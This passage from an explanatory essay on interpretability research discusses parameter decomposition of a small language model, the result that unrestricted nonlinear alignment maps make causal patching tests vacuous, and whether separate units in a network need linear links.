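3. Weaken the unnecessary subcomponents in many combinations, some random and some chosen by a search for the most damaging combination. Adjust everything so that the model's output changes as little as possible.
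4. Penalise the total amount of necessity, with an extra penalty for subcomponents that are necessary on many tokens.

The third step requires the unnecessary subcomponents to be removable in any combination. Suppose subcomponent A adds 2 to a logit and subcomponent B subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 2, so the method counts both as necessary. A method that only tested removing everything outside a circuit at once would miss them.

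This requirement also rules out a trivial solution. An analyst could invent a separate component for every input in the dataset, choose it to give the right output for that input, and declare all the others unnecessary. This would reproduce the model perfectly without explaining how it works. The solution fails when the supposedly unnecessary components are partly switched on, because they interfere with one another.

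### What the decomposition found

Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active subcomponents. Processing a token required 205 of them on average. When they gave the method up to eight times as much capacity, the number of subcomponents it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders given more capacity used nearly all of it, often by splitting a broad feature into narrower ones. The stable count is some evidence that the subcomponents depend more on the model than on the method's settings.

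Many attention subcomponents spanned more than one head. In the second layer, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent together made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect. An analyst who treated each head as a unit would describe several heads with similar behaviour and miss that they share a mechanism.

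The units don't yet reproduce the model well. With only the necessary subcomponents kept at each token, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition was fairly robust when the search for a damaging combination ran for 20 steps, but at 160 steps the output didn't resemble the original at all. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, since a search can exploit noise in circuits the model is hardly using. They have no settled rule for how much robustness is enough.

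In one example, six subcomponents were enough to produce the model's answer, but they were a small part of what the model used to produce it. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59, and the six subcomponents alone raised this to 0.90. Four of them carried information about "princess" forward through the last attention layer, and two promoted a pronoun after "lost". But when Bushnaq and colleagues left the other subcomponents partly on, in the most damaging combination they found, the probability fell below 0.0005. A graph trained to withstand such combinations needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability could fall to 0.44.

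Some subcomponents also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the reading along $v_c$ was positive and the other when it was negative. The extra penalty in the fourth step is meant to separate these cases. Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as one possible stand-in for simplicity, and say they lack a general measure of a subcomponent's simplicity.

### Which of these links are linear

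The method doesn't directly select for linear links. Whether a link is linear depends on which matrix the receiving subcomponent belongs to.

| Receiving matrix | What lies between it and the subcomponents before it | Linear apart from normalisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | the residual stream | yes |
| Feed-forward input | the residual stream | yes |
| Feed-forward output | the block's neurons | no |
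| Attention output | the attention heads | no |

In this model, 16 of the 24 matrices receive their input linearly, apart from normalisation, and the other eight receive it through neurons or attention. Two other ways of choosing units keep all the computation but put the nonlinear steps in different places. Each transcoder feature contains its own threshold, and the links between features are linear once the gates are frozen. Bushnaq and colleagues place boundaries on both sides of the neurons, so the nonlinear steps fall in the links.

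The links through neurons could be very complicated, because each neuron can combine every subcomponent of the input matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to expect simpler links. If a block contains two unrelated circuits, interference between them would cause errors, so training should discourage it. They also estimated how often pairs of subcomponents strongly drive the same neurons on the same tokens, and found that most pairs overlapped little. Many of the larger overlaps were within groups of related subcomponents, or involved a few subcomponents that were active almost everywhere. They call the investigation very preliminary, and their measure doesn't show how much an overlap affects the output.

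Their graphs of information flow don't settle the matter either. Each arrow is a gradient multiplied by an activation, so it shows how strongly the source influences the target on one prompt, but not what function turns the source's activity into the target's.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

An analyst can also start from an algorithm and look for its variables in the network. This requires an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. The analyst replaces a variable's value on one input with its value from another, then checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search, which learned the directions in the dispute over subspace patching, uses a linear alignment map.

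Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes empty if the map can be any nonlinear function. Almost any network then matches almost any algorithm that gives the same answers. Their proof relies on the following premises:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses track of which input it received.
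- From each layer, the rest of the network can still produce every possible output, including from activations that no ordinary input causes.
- Each layer has enough dimensions to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

A small example shows why these premises are enough. Suppose a network outputs a OR b, and someone claims that it first computes m = a XOR b and n = a AND b, and then outputs m OR n. The four inputs produce four different activations, so a flexible map can label each one with the right values of m and n. Patching may require m and n to both be 1, a combination that no input produces. The map can assign this combination to an unused activation that leads the later layers to output 1. The claim therefore passes every test, whether or not the network computes XOR anywhere.

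Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice. With sufficiently flexible maps, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for the Mary task on 100% of the patching tests, even though such models can't do the task. Evidently, the map can supply the computation the network lacks.

### The case for restricted maps

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. This is well justified in a transformer, because attention heads and feed-forward blocks read the residual stream through fixed matrices. If a linear map can extract a variable, a later component could read it in one step (normalisation aside). The network may never have computed a variable in a usable form if extracting it takes a deep nonlinear map. For the same reason, Xu and colleagues defined usable information relative to a limited set of functions for extracting it.

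Sutter and colleagues reply that this restriction assumes that networks encode their variables linearly. If a network encodes some of them nonlinearly, a linear map will miss those. Without the restriction, there is no agreed way to decide how much accuracy justifies a more complicated map. They conclude that patching tests are informative only when combined with an assumption about how networks encode information.

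That seems right, but some assumptions are still less arbitrary than others. Researchers can test a restricted map on new inputs, on shuffled labels and on networks with random weights. Saha and colleagues' linear maps failed on shuffled labels, as they should. A map that can fit a random network is too flexible to pass this kind of control. New inputs alone are a weaker test, because a map that has learned the algorithm itself will also work on them.

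Parameter decomposition instead requires any combination of subcomponents to be a set of weights for the original architecture. Units can therefore interact nonlinearly, but the analyst can't add a kind of computation that the architecture lacks. This restriction doesn't guarantee that the units are right, since the decomposition with a separate component for every input also satisfied it, and only the ablations ruled that decomposition out.

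### Do separate units need linear links?

Two units can be distinct even if the link between them is nonlinear. A thermostat controls a furnace through a switch that is either on or off. The furnace's response to temperature is a step, which is highly nonlinear, but the two devices are still separate units because a single signal connects them and it has the same effect every time.

A linear link between two components is also not enough to make them distinct units. If one layer passes information to another through a dense 768 × 768 matrix, almost any change in the first layer affects every part of the second. An analyst can then say little about the second layer without knowing the whole state of the first.

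Linearity matters more for wide links, which carry many signals. To describe an arbitrary smooth link, an analyst might record the target's response to every combination of 10 values per signal. One signal requires 10 measurements, two require 100, and ten require 10 billion. A linear link with ten signals requires only 11 numbers for each output, including the offset. A narrow link is therefore easy to describe even if it is nonlinear, but a wide link is manageable only if it is linear or has some other simple structure.

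The S-inhibition heads and name-mover heads in GPT-2 small look like the thermostat and furnace. Most of the signal from each S-inhibition head to a name-mover's query travels through a one-dimensional channel, and the query then affects the output through a softmax. The heads are good candidates for separate units even though this effect is nonlinear.

Stability is harder to establish than narrowness. Franco and colleagues found that the signals heads use can change with the order of the names or small differences in wording. In the four-layer model, 95 of the 150 subcomponents for "The princess lost" also appeared at the same positions in the graph for "The prince lost", but the subcomponents that carried the information about "princess" forward did not.
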